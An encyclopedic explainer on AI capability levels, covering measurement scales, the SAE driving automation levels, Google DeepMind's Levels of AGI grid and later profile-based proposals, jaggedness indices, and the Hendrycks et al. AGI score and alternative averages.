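# AI capability levels as rough reference points, and the debate over when each will be reached

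## What a capability level says and what it does not

A capability level is a named band of ability used to classify AI systems. Researchers at Google DeepMind have a level called "Competent AGI", OpenAI has one called "Innovators", and the scenario *AI 2027* gives a date for the "superhuman coder". Most schemes lead up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Some go on to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that outperforms all humans across a wide range of tasks. Companies tie safety measures to levels, and forecasters try to predict when each will be reached. Informed people can give dates decades apart for what sounds like the same level.

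Assigning a capability level to a model requires decisions beyond measuring its performance. If a model solves 412 out of a set of 500 problems, anyone with the same model and problems can repeat that count. Calling the model "competent" also means deciding what competence consists of, where the cut-off lies, and that this model is above it. The cut-off may be a number, such as 80% of that problem set, or only a description with no test behind it. Either way, the label leaves out much of the detail, since a model that barely reaches a level gets the same label as one near the top of it.

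### Order without distance

The usual vocabulary for this comes from psychology. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and then asked what each kind of rule lets people do with the numerals.

The finishing places in a marathon form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. The runner in second place beat the runner in third, but their places don't indicate whether the gap was a second or ten minutes. The clock times at which the runners cross the line form an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful because the gap from 12:10 to 12:20 equals the gap from 12:40 to 12:50. Stevens also described ratio scales, such as elapsed time, on which "twice as long" also makes sense, and nominal scales, on which numbers serve only as names, like those on football shirts.

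His test for a calculation is whether its result holds under every renumbering that keeps the information in the scale. For an ordinal scale, that means any renumbering that preserves the order. Averages fail this test because comparisons between them can depend on the numerals chosen. Suppose system A is at level 1 in mathematics and level 4 in writing, while system B is at level 2 in both. The averages are 2.5 and 2, so A looks stronger. If the four levels are renumbered 1, 5, 6 and 7, the order is the same, but A averages 4 and B averages 5. Medians and percentiles hold up better because the middle case stays in the middle when the levels are renumbered.

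Extrapolation fails for the same reason. An ordinal scale doesn't measure the size of the steps between levels. If AI went from level 1 to level 3 between 2024 and 2026, forecasting level 5 for 2028 would assume that the next two steps are the same size as the last two. If the scheme had split level 4 into two levels, the same reasoning would put the top level in 2029, even though the technology would be no different.

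Statisticians have never fully accepted these prohibitions. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use the scheme ignore both the classical criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and said the error depends on how unequal the steps are. That concession supports averaging scores from a psychologist's long questionnaire, where the steps may be nearly equal, but it gives much less support for averaging five or six bands of AI ability whose widths nobody has tried to equalize. Percentage scores have part of the same problem. They are valid counts of solved problems, but a rise from 40% to 50% need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 85% to 95%.

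### The driving levels

AI researchers cite the levels of driving automation as the precedent. In *Position*, the paper that set out Google DeepMind's levels, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue that a standard set of driving levels allowed clear discussion of policy and progress in autonomous vehicles, and that levels of AGI could do the same. SAE International, an engineering association, first issued the driving levels in 2014, building largely on an earlier German scheme and adding a sixth level at the top. The current version is its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

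What separates the levels is who does which part of the driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
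| 3, conditional | System | System | Human, who must stay ready | Limited conditions |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

For the person in the driver's seat, the most important difference is between levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says that if you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving.

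Regulators and firms use the levels as a short way to refer to a division of responsibility. The US Department of Transportation wrote the six levels into its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which made the document that defines them the de facto global standard, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. China has a national standard with levels from L0 to L5, and its industry ministry counts new cars by level. Analysts at S&P Global Mobility (2026) forecast car sales by level.

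SAE describes its levels as "assigned, rather than measured", because no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, so a Level 5 feature remains Level 5 even if it meets one road it can't handle, and a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 with a safety driver aboard. SAE also calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", and denies that they imply any ranking by merit, sophistication or order of deployment. This goes a little far, because each step from 0 to 4 gives the machine another part of the job, and SAE's own account of how it adapted the German scheme refers to "a step-wise progression through the levels". The levels are ordered by how much of the driving the machine takes over, and problems arise when people read other orders into them.

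Each SAE level of driving automation reflects both the system's role and the conditions in which it can perform that role, so the levels can't be read as a scale of technical difficulty. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer.

Products don't have to move up the levels in order. At the end of 2021, Mercedes-Benz won German approval for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that let drivers take their eyes off the road and watch a film. According to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese trade report, it worked only up to 64 km/h, on congested motorways, by day, in good weather and on mapped stretches. The S-Class that Mercedes launched in January 2026 replaces it with a Level 2 system that, according to InsideEVs, can also drive on city streets as long as the driver keeps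 watching. Many customers will probably find the Level 2 car more useful. The company's technology chief now wants to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, which Mercedes is testing in robotaxis in Abu Dhabi, although WardsAuto had reported plans for a faster Level 3 system too.

Mercedes calls its new system "Level 2++", a label that Bierenkoven repeats in quotation marks in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. "Level 2+" is also widely used. SAE rules out qualified and fractional levels because they blur who is responsible, which is the one thing the scheme makes clear. The German regulator approved the system as plain Level 2 in November 2026, and the driver remains responsible (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*).

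Blurring the difference between levels can be dangerous. *智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶* ("Assisted driving is not automated driving", 2026), a column in China's Economic Daily (经济日报), accuses some carmakers of deliberately obscuring the limits of Level 2 in their advertising. It describes a case in Suzhou in which a car with its navigation assistant on killed a man who was setting out a warning triangle behind his broken-down vehicle. The Level 2 system could not recognize or avoid stationary obstacles. The court gave the driver an eleven-month suspended sentence.

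The levels of driving automation are a weaker precedent for AI capability levels than they seem. A carmaker can set the level of its own product by declaring what the driver must do, whereas a claim that a model is competent at most cognitive tasks has to be tested. The driving levels show that a coarse scheme can give lawyers, engineers and journalists a common language, but they are poor evidence that such a scheme can track progress.

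### Why people use coarse levels anyway

A common language is still worth having. Without one, a company that announces "AGI" and a critic who denies it may agree on every fact about the system and differ only over the word. Morris and colleagues place the view that the chatbots of 2023 already counted as AGI at their lowest level of general AI, "Emerging". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is several levels higher. Levels like these let people keep their own definitions of AGI and still understand what others mean by the term.

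People can also use levels to plan before good tests exist. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark because they thought choosing the tasks was too complex and needed too much outside input. But a rough description is enough for a government or a safety team to start asking what it would want in place before AI matches the median skilled worker at most desk jobs. Planners don't need to agree on the pass mark either. If one person would set it at 80% of tasks and another at 95%, they can still agree that today's system falls short of both, or clears both.

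A capability level also gives forecasters something specific to predict. No one could later check an answer to "How fast will AI improve?", but they might be able to check an answer to "When will AI reach this level?" if the wording is precise enough. Loose wording can allow a fluke to count. For example, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a collection of odd prose and verse by a computer program called Racter, was published in 1984. Anyone forecasting when the first book by a machine would be published would have had to count it, even though it showed next to nothing about machine authorship. An operationalization prevents this by specifying the tasks, pass marks and conditions that turn the description of a level into a test.

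Capability levels are coarse, but numbering them can make them look like measurements. Morris and colleagues describe their own placement of systems as "approximate", and write that unambiguous classification would need a standardized benchmark. People who repeat the number rarely include such caveats, so "Level 2" in a headline sounds like a finding. A fraction such as 2.5 sounds even more precise, though the underlying judgment is too rough to justify a decimal place.

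A capability level also doesn't show which tasks were chosen or whom the system was compared with. Translating Finnish better than half of all adults shows almost nothing about a system, since most adults know no Finnish, whereas translating it better than half of all professional translators would show considerable skill. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the relevant skill, which is sensible but leaves room for argument about who those adults are. They also leave open which tasks to include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether the people in the comparison may use software tools. Each of those choices could move a system up or down a level.

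AI systems are far above people at some tasks and below them at others, so a system can do things that belong to a high level while failing tasks from a low one. Progress therefore need not follow the order of the levels, though people often expect it to. If a level requires most tasks on a list, a system's rating can stay the same for years while it gains one ability after another, then change when it gains the last few it needs. The order in which abilities arrive also matters. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, which may be a dangerous combination. A single number for the level would not distinguish this system from one that acquired ethical reasoning first.

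### Where a date comes from

Forecasts of when a level will be reached are usually medians. A forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and a group's median is the middle answer among its members. A median is compatible with wide uncertainty. Someone with a median of 2040 may give a 10% chance that the level is reached by 2029 and a 25% chance that it is reached after 2080. People tend to prefer medians to averages because an average can't give a date once anyone assigns some probability to "never", while a median still can as long as "never" gets less than half.

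Behind each such date are two judgments, how fast AI will improve and how far away the threshold is. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how they mix. Suppose AI can now complete tasks that take a skilled person one working day, and that this length doubles at a steady rate. The time to reach a threshold is then

years to threshold = (number of doublings needed) × (years per doubling).

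Starting from one-day tasks, a threshold of four days is two doublings away, and a threshold of 256 days, about a working year, is eight. Anna expects a doubling every six months and thinks the level requires year-long tasks, so she predicts it will be reached in four years. Ben expects a doubling every twelve months but thinks four-day tasks are enough, so he predicts two years. Ben expects slower progress but gives the earlier date, so a reader who saw only the two dates would think he was the more excited about AI progress.

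If Anna and Ben both adopt the year-long threshold, Anna still says four years and Ben says eight. That gap is a disagreement about the technology, and evidence on the speed of progress could narrow it. Such evidence would not have usefully narrowed their original gap, because part of that gap was about the meaning of a word. Real cases are messier, since the rate of progress may change and people may doubt that task length is the right thing to track. Still, wording has a large effect in practice. In surveys of AI researchers, two descriptions of much the same level have drawn median dates decades apart.

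## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

By 2023 the term AGI had so many meanings that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who wanted to grade progress toward it, began by comparing nine definitions. The group included the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who had helped popularize the term. The definitions ranged from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to OpenAI's charter. From the comparison, they drew six principles that any definition of AGI should meet.

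"Levels of AGI" argues that a definition of AGI should specify what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or resemble a brain. The definition should require both generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, and performance, how well it handles them. Morris and colleagues argue that breadth isn't enough if a model often makes mistakes when it writes code or does mathematics. They are responding to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had argued that the chatbots of 2023 already were AGI because they could do so many kinds of things. The paper limits the tasks to cognitive ones, which excludes cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, one of five tests that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had proposed. It says the tasks should include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

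The other principles concern testing. A system that could do a job counts as capable of it even if legal or safety concerns prevent its deployment. Test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even when those are hard to score automatically. A definition should also mark stages on the way to AGI rather than a single endpoint, which is why the paper uses levels.

### The grid

The scheme is a grid whose rows grade performance. Its columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. The table gives some of the examples Morris and colleagues placed in the grid in 2023.

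| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
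| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso", and some later papers still use that name. The revision changed the word and left the 99th percentile alone.

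A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they classed them as "Emerging AGI". Morris and colleagues also wanted developers to publish each model's full mix of levels in its documentation, so that users would know where it was weak.

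The Emerging level is wide because its two limits refer to different groups of people. It starts at the ability of an unskilled person and ends just below that of the median skilled adult. In translation, it would include everyone from a tourist with a phrase book to a professional slightly below the median. A chatbot could therefore improve a great deal and still be rated Emerging.

The example systems show how approximate the placements are. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert, which should mean that it beats 90% of people who can draw. But they justify the rating by saying that its pictures are better than most people could draw, which is a much easier standard. They also point out that it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and that in practice it might be only Competent because most users couldn't write good enough prompts.

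Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the 2023 grid's division of systems into narrow and general. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that people need to know how general a system is to forecast its effects. They propose six levels, from no ability in any domain (G.0) to the whole range of human cognitive tasks (G.5). AlphaGo, which only plays Go, is at G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car is at G.2, while the 2023 grid would class both as narrow. The objection seems right, since Morris and colleagues themselves define generality as a range of tasks, and a range can be wider or narrower. But GPT-3.5 and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at G.3, and deciding whether a system reaches the next level is still hard, because it requires success in "the majority" of human cognitive domains, which someone has to list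 and count.

### Capability and autonomy

Morris and colleagues rated autonomy separately from the grid, on a scale of six levels. At level 0, people work without AI. At levels 1 to 5, AI serves in turn as a tool (a grammar checker), a consultant that people call on (a model that summarizes documents), a collaborator (a chess program to train with), an expert that leads the work while a human gives guidance, and an agent that acts on its own.

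More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people still decide how much to allow. Even if fully self-driving cars were everywhere, a driving instructor would want a car that the pupil had to drive. The choice matters because each level of autonomy brings its own risks. Morris and colleagues list over-reliance when AI serves as a tool, mass labor displacement when it serves as an expert, and misalignment and concentration of power when it acts as an agent. Anthropic's safety levels, by contrast, prescribe safeguards for dangerous capabilities.

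*Levels of AGI* expected full autonomy to become practical only with Exceptional AGI or ASI, but allowed that a general system might be given more independence in the tasks it did best. Programming has become one such case. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, models that he still rated as Emerging could complete several-hour coding tasks at an expert level by early 2026. Someone who knew only their overall level would have underestimated how much programming people could delegate to them.

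### How many tasks are enough?

Morris and colleagues don't settle what share of tasks a general system must pass. In one place they ask for a given performance on "most" cognitive tasks. In another they would accept a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark, but then say that the share will be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that it has not reached a level. Taken strictly, a few such failures would disqualify a system however many other tasks it passed.

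An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a benchmark covers ten abilities, and a system scores at these percentiles of skilled adults:

95, 95, 92, 91, 90, 90, 85, 60, 55, 20.

We rank the scores from highest to lowest and count down the list until we have included the required share of them. The last score counted sets the level.

| Abilities that must reach the level | Deciding score | Level |
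|---|---|---|
| More than half | 6th best: 90 | Expert |
| Nine in ten | 9th best: 55 | Competent |
| All | 10th best: 20 | Emerging |

The same ten scores give three different levels, depending on the rule used. Someone who requires most abilities to pass would conclude that Expert AGI had arrived, while someone who requires all of them to pass would conclude that Competent AGI had not. If both had made forecasts, each could claim to have been right under their own rule.

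The kind of progress that raises a system's level also depends on the rule. If engineers raise the weakest ability from the 20th percentile to the 50th, the system becomes Competent under the strictest rule, but its level doesn't change under the others. If they instead raise the abilities at the 85th, 60th and 55th percentiles to the 90th, the system becomes Expert under the nine-in-ten rule but remains Emerging under the strictest.

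Even with an agreed rule, whoever writes the list can change the result. Suppose the designers split the system's weakest ability, social understanding, into reading emotions, negotiating and cooperating, and the system is at the 20th percentile in each. The six abilities at or above the 90th percentile are now only half of the twelve on the list. The system's performance hasn't changed, but it drops from Expert to Competent under the rule of "most", and from Competent to Emerging under the nine-in-ten rule.

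Morris and colleagues had reasons for leaving all this open. They argue that tasks are difficult to choose and that nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do. A benchmark would have to be "living", with testers adding new tasks as they think of them. The most realistic tasks are often open-ended, so people have to judge the results. They also didn't want to require a perfect score, because individual humans are generally intelligent and still fail at many tasks.

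These are good reasons not to treat any pass mark as final, but weaker reasons not to propose one at all. "Levels of AGI" could have included a trial list with a provisional mark of, say, 90%, with both to be revised later. The paper includes a rule of that kind only as an example of what the researchers hesitate to specify. Still, most people would probably have treated a provisional number from Google DeepMind as official, and developers would have trained models to reach it.

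A later Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (2026), gives a more theoretical defense of leaving the thresholds vague. It treats intelligence as a continuum, using a hypothetical score for how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. It argues that AGI and ASI don't need precise thresholds as long as the two are clearly far apart. That works for discussing how AI might get from one to the other, but it's less helpful for deciding whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2031, because the answer may depend on where the threshold lies.

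### The floor of a jagged profile

The hypothetical system has a jagged profile, meaning it is excellent at some things and poor at others in a pattern few people would show. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spoke of "jagged intelligence" in 2024. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, thinks Karpathy probably took the word "jagged" from a 2023 paper about a "jagged technological frontier", co-written by the management scholar Ethan Mollick.

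Some of the people behind the grid have since tried to measure this unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model's score on each task with the scores of a human group:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation.

A z of 0 means that the model matches the human average, and a z of 1 means that it is one standard deviation above it. The values are capped, for example at 3 and −3, so that one extremely superhuman result doesn't swamp the rest. A model's jaggedness index is the standard deviation of its z-scores. A low index doesn't mean that a model is capable, because a model that is equally bad at everything gets an index of 0.

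Their worked example uses two of Google's models and two tests, the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

If human scores follow a normal curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in about the top 3% in mathematics and the bottom 16% on the puzzles. Its successor was in about the top 1% in mathematics and the top third on the puzzles. Most of the improvement came where the older model was weak, which made the profile smoother. Two tests measure very little of what a model can do, and the numbers are meant only to illustrate the method.

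The jaggedness paper also reinterprets the levels. Morris and colleagues describe a system's AGI level as the "floor" of its general capability, with spikes of higher ability above it. They give no formula for the floor, so it might allow a few low scores, but it is plainly stricter than the "most" in the 2023 wording. The invented system would be Expert under the old wording and, if the floor is its worst score, Emerging under the new one. On the same reading, the two Gemini tests show the floor rising from Emerging to Competent in one generation.

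A floor is useful for someone who wants to leave a system to do a varied job unsupervised, because failures often come from the weakest skill the job requires. It's less useful as a warning. Morris and colleagues think that uneven systems that are strong in the right areas could transform parts of the economy long before the floor reaches AGI, and that anyone who tracked only the floor could be taken by surprise.

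People's opinions of AI may also shape whether they judge it by its floor or its peak, as much as that choice shapes their opinions. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that people who stress AI's best performances tend to rate its capabilities highly overall, while those who stress its worst tend to rate them low. Mollick judged by the peaks when he wrote in April 2025 that the leading models of the time could credibly count as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but still unreliable enough to need human experts alongside them.

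### Compared with whom?

A system's level can depend as much on the reference group, the people whose scores define the percentiles, as on the pass rule. Suppose the adults skilled at some task are exactly the top fifth of all adults. They span the 80th to 100th percentiles of all adults, so their median is at the 90th. A system that matches that median is Competent compared with skilled adults and Expert compared with all adults.

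The general rule is short. If the skilled group is the top fraction s of all adults, a system that beats a fraction p of the group beats

1 − s × (1 − p)

of all adults. For the top fifth, the 90th percentile of the skilled is the 98th percentile of everyone. For a skill that only the top 2% have, even the median of the skilled is at the 99th percentile of everyone, so a Competent system would look Exceptional. Real groups are less tidy, since some professionals are worse than some amateurs, but the effect is the same in kind.

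The effect is largest for rare skills, such as translating Finnish, and nearly disappears for common ones, such as recognizing a friend's face. Changing the reference group can therefore alter the shape of a profile as well as its height, making a system look more or less jagged.

The Gemini example contains such a mixture. The paper describes the mathematics baseline as expert, and AIME takers are indeed students who did well in an earlier round. The puzzle baseline is closer to ordinary adults. The model's lead in mathematics would have been much larger against ordinary adults, and its profile more jagged.

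Todd defends the choice of skilled adults by pointing out that employers don't hire randomly selected people for most jobs, so beating a randomly selected person isn't very interesting. That is convincing for questions about jobs, but the ordinary adult seems the more natural comparison for judging whether a machine has the general abilities of a human being. Google DeepMind's next attempt at measurement moved toward that comparison.

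### A profile in place of a level

In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team that included Legg and Morris proposed a way to do the testing that the 2023 paper had left for later. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties, drawing on psychology and neuroscience. Eight are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions
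- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be kept private so that no developer can train a model on the answers, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. The evaluators then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary (high school) education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms in each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

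The invented system from earlier would appear on such a chart as nine scores above the middle of the human range and one far below it. The chart's main improvement on the grid is that it makes the weakness obvious without requiring anyone to decide whether to call the system Expert or Emerging. The economist Gans (2026) makes a related case for businesses in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, arguing that AI providers should report performance by category of task so that each organization can weight the categories to fit its own work.

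The proposal is more specific than the grid. It names the abilities and describes the comparison group in enough detail for someone to recruit one. Burnell and colleagues also want each score to include an estimate of its uncertainty, partly because a generative model can give very different answers when given the same task twice.

The results still depend a good deal on judgment, because evaluators have to combine many task scores into one score per faculty, and Burnell and colleagues leave the method open. Memory, for instance, includes both general knowledge, where models are far ahead of any person, and the recall of particular past events. A model with superb general knowledge but poor recall of events might score near the human median for memory, even though it was near the median at neither. Averaging all the faculties into one AGI score would hide even more of these differences.

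Tools are another difficulty. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use. But if a system can search the internet during a history test, the result reflects its searching more than its memory. Giving the human participants the same search engine makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

The paper also does not specify which profile would amount to AGI. It describes a system above the human median in all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real-world settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but the paper calls for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. It also holds that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". This brings back the strictest pass rule, which requires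 every ability to reach the mark, but applies it to ten broad faculties instead of an open-ended list of tasks. According to the paper, researchers still have to find out how much a low score in one faculty matters for actual work.

The 2026 percentiles can't be carried over to the 2023 grid, where "Competent" means the median of people who have the skill in question. The 2026 median is that of adults who finished secondary school, whatever their skills. A model could beat 95% of the 2026 sample on legal knowledge and still be worse than most lawyers. *From AGI to ASI* seems to use a third reference group. It sets AGI at the performance of the median human on most cognitive tasks, according to PaperAgent's *Google Predicts AGI Could Reach ASI in as Few as 10 Years*.

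### Where current models stand

Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with three hypothetical systems, and no complete profile of a real model seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The obstacle was a lack of suitable tests. The paper finds large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and notes that many of the good benchmarks are public, so models may have seen the answers. Mineault and Griffiths (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, found much the same gaps and suspect that they help explain why AI abilities are so uneven. They think progress is fast where data and tests are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. If so, a profile based on today's benchmarks would overstate what models can do, because their weakest abilities are the least likely to be tested.

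Google DeepMind tried to fill the gaps with a public competition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The results came out on June 1. According to nocode.tech's *AI slop just won $25,000 from DeepMind*, other participants dismissed one of the four grand-prize winners as AI-generated "slop". The dispute suggests that good tests of these abilities are hard to find, and perhaps hard to recognize, though it doesn't discredit the other entries.

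Ratings on the 2023 grid are informal. In the most explicit one, from early 2026, Todd rated the models of the time as Emerging AGI but not yet Competent. He granted that they were superhuman at reading and recalling text and expert at many scientific questions with known answers. But he judged them worse than almost all humans at managing projects lasting more than a couple of days, navigating visually, dealing with people who try to cheat them, and learning from experience over long periods. AI has advanced quickly since then, so parts of this list may be out of date.

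His argument also shows why the lack of a pass rule matters. He lists tasks that almost anyone can do and the models couldn't, which is a good way to show how poor their weakest abilities are. But under the 2023 wording, the models would stay at Emerging only if they fell short on most cognitive tasks, and his list doesn't show that. Settling the question would require counting the tasks they can do, and there is still no agreed list of tasks to use.

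In a December 2025 podcast, *The arrival of AGI* (2025), Legg used different terms, describing levels that run from "minimal AGI" to "full AGI". Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that Google and DeepMind had launched an institute in September 2026 to study the consequences of AGI. On the DeepMind Institute's website, Legg and two other Google executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, introduce the institute with the words "As we near AGI", which implies that they thought AGI had not yet arrived.

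The newest evidence on the floor comes from Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of very easy questions that Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, explains that most benchmarks test how hard a problem a model can solve, whereas this one checks whether it gets simple things right every time. Its 544 prompts consist of 136 questions and three variations on each, with tasks such as counting blocks or reading a sign. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% when it had to be right every time. That would be a pass for someone who requires a system to succeed at most tasks, or even nine in ten, but someone who thinks a few ordinary failures disqualify a system could cite the other 7.6%.

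## A single AGI score, and separate levels for each ability

Two proposals from 2025 were meant to make the grading of AI more exact. One gives a system a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. The other rates AI on nine separate scales and gives no overall result.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed the score in *A Definition of AGI*. The paper's 33 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus, whose cooking test Google DeepMind had ruled out as too physical. By their definition, an AI is AGI if it at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult.

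### How the score works

To turn that sentence into tests, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. For more than a century, researchers have given people large batteries of mental tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find which results rise and fall together. The theory organizes their findings into three tiers of abilities. The bottom tier contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling a list or working out a hidden rule. These group into broad abilities, such as working memory. The top tier is a general factor, g, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. Nearly all the major IQ tests now draw on the theory.

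Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad domains and gave each one ten points, so the total is a percentage. They divided each domain's points among narrower abilities. In reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or intend) are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. GPT-5 got seven of the ten reasoning points. It lost two on induction and the one for adaptation, which requires inferring an unstated sorting rule from hearing only "right" or "wrong" after each attempt.

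| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
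| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks behind these numbers, give examples, and invite anyone to grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. They argue that this method will stay useful longer than a fixed set of questions, which rarely covers the whole ability and which developers can train on. But two graders can reach different totals, so the 57% depends partly on the grader's judgment.

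Both models scored zero for storing new memories. Developers work around this by putting more text into the context window, the amount a model can take in at once, or by letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They think that long contexts take a lot of computation and won't be enough for jobs that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. They also think that people who mistake the workarounds for real memory will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

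In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and there seems to be no published score for a 2026 model. The model that scored 57% is now more than a year old.

A score of 100% stands for someone who has mastered every tested area, which is a higher bar than "well-educated" suggests, and many graduates would presumably fall short of it. But a system gets no credit for exceeding that bar. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a successor could become the best mathematician in the world without gaining a point. The score therefore shows which human abilities a system lacks much better than it shows how powerful the system is. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it doesn't directly predict automation.

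### One total, many profiles

A system that scores six out of ten in every domain averages 60%, and so does one with full marks in six domains and zero in the other four. The first is middling at everything, while the second might write superbly but be unable to see, hear, reason about anything new or remember what happened yesterday.

The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, lets strengths make up for weaknesses in this way. The geometric mean is much less forgiving. To calculate it, multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root:

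geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

The first system still gets 60%. The second gets 0, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants to replace the ordinary average for this reason. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls further below 0, the result gets closer to the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati didn't want to pick one value of p, so he averaged the results for all values from −1 to 1.

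| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Fourati's combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |

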